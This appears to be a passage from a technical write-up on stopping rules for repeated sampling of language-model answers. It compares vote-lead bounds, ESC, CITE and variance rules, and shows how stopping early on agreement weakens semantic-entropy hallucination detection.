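$$v_1 - v_2 \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\ln\big(p_1/(1-p_1)\big)} \right\rceil$$

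At $\delta = 0.05$, a lead of two votes is enough if the split is 0.9 to 0.1, but a 0.6 to 0.4 split requires a lead of eight. In this version, the user knows the probabilities in advance and only has to find out which answer has which. The entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the user would know it before the first sample. Huang and colleagues also treat the case where the true probabilities could be any of several candidate lists. For more than two answers, they prove that tracking the two highest counts and the combined total of the rest is enough to match the best possible rule as the required confidence approaches 100%.

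Other stopping rules differ mainly in the guarantee they offer. *BARS* (2026) describes ESC, which stops sampling when the last few answers are identical. ESC is easy to run but gives no error rate. *CITE* (2026) controls how often the system wrongly certifies an answer as the model's most common one. This guarantee has to account for repeated checking, because checking the votes after every answer creates more opportunities to stop on a lead that arose by chance.

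*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, distinguishes rules that stop when an estimate is precise enough from rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis. Ciosek and colleagues use the first kind of rule, and Aggarwal and colleagues use the second. The paper also notes that a Bayesian belief remains valid whatever rule ended the sampling. That depends on the prior and the model of the data being right, so a poor belief about $K$ matters more when the stopping rule also uses that belief.

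### Stopping on early agreement

A voting rule can stop sampling when it has enough samples to choose an answer but too few to detect a hallucination. Suppose the main meaning has probability 0.8. Four resamples all agree on it 41% of the time, and the voting rule then correctly picks it. But the plug-in entropy estimate from those four resamples is zero, while the true entropy is 0.50.

The loss is largest when disagreement is rare but informative. In an earlier example, each resample disagreed with a wrong answer 18% of the time and with a right one 8% of the time, and 15 resamples gave an AUROC of 0.79. If the system stops whenever the first four resamples match the scored answer, 45% of wrong answers and 72% of right ones get a score of zero. The AUROC then cannot exceed 0.71, however many resamples the system draws for the remaining questions.

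*Adaptive Termination for Multi-round Parallel Reasoning* (2025) computes semantic entropy after each round of reasoning and stops once it falls below its first-round value. This may be a sensible way to choose an answer, but using the final entropy as a detection score would favor estimates that happened to be low.

The variance rule largely avoids this problem if the bounds are correct. When the sampled texts agree, it stops early only if they account for most of the probability, which limits how much disagreement can remain undetected. It might stop after a single text with probability 0.95, but not after four agreeing texts with a combined probability of 0.1. The rule still passes wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, and more resampling would not change that.

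A system that only has to flag answers might do better to stop sampling once the entropy is clearly above or below the alarm threshold. On the hard question above, the bounds of 0.3 and 0.2 guarantee an entropy of at least 0.50 for any number of meanings, so with a threshold of 0.4 the system could flag the answer immediately. Questions close to the threshold would get more samples, because they are the only ones where another sample could change the decision.

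Any such rule loses some of the speed of parallel generation, because the system must examine each answer before deciding whether to request another. Drawing two or three answers at a time is a reasonable compromise. The rule can also save little computation if the software reuses a long prompt. In the earlier example with a 2,000-token document, going from ten resamples to six would reduce the tokens processed by only 4%.

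Better estimates and stopping rules may help more by reducing computation than by catching additional errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that existing self-consistency detectors perform nearly as well as a detector trained on labelled answers with the same access to the model's text. This leaves little room to improve detection using the same kind of evidence.
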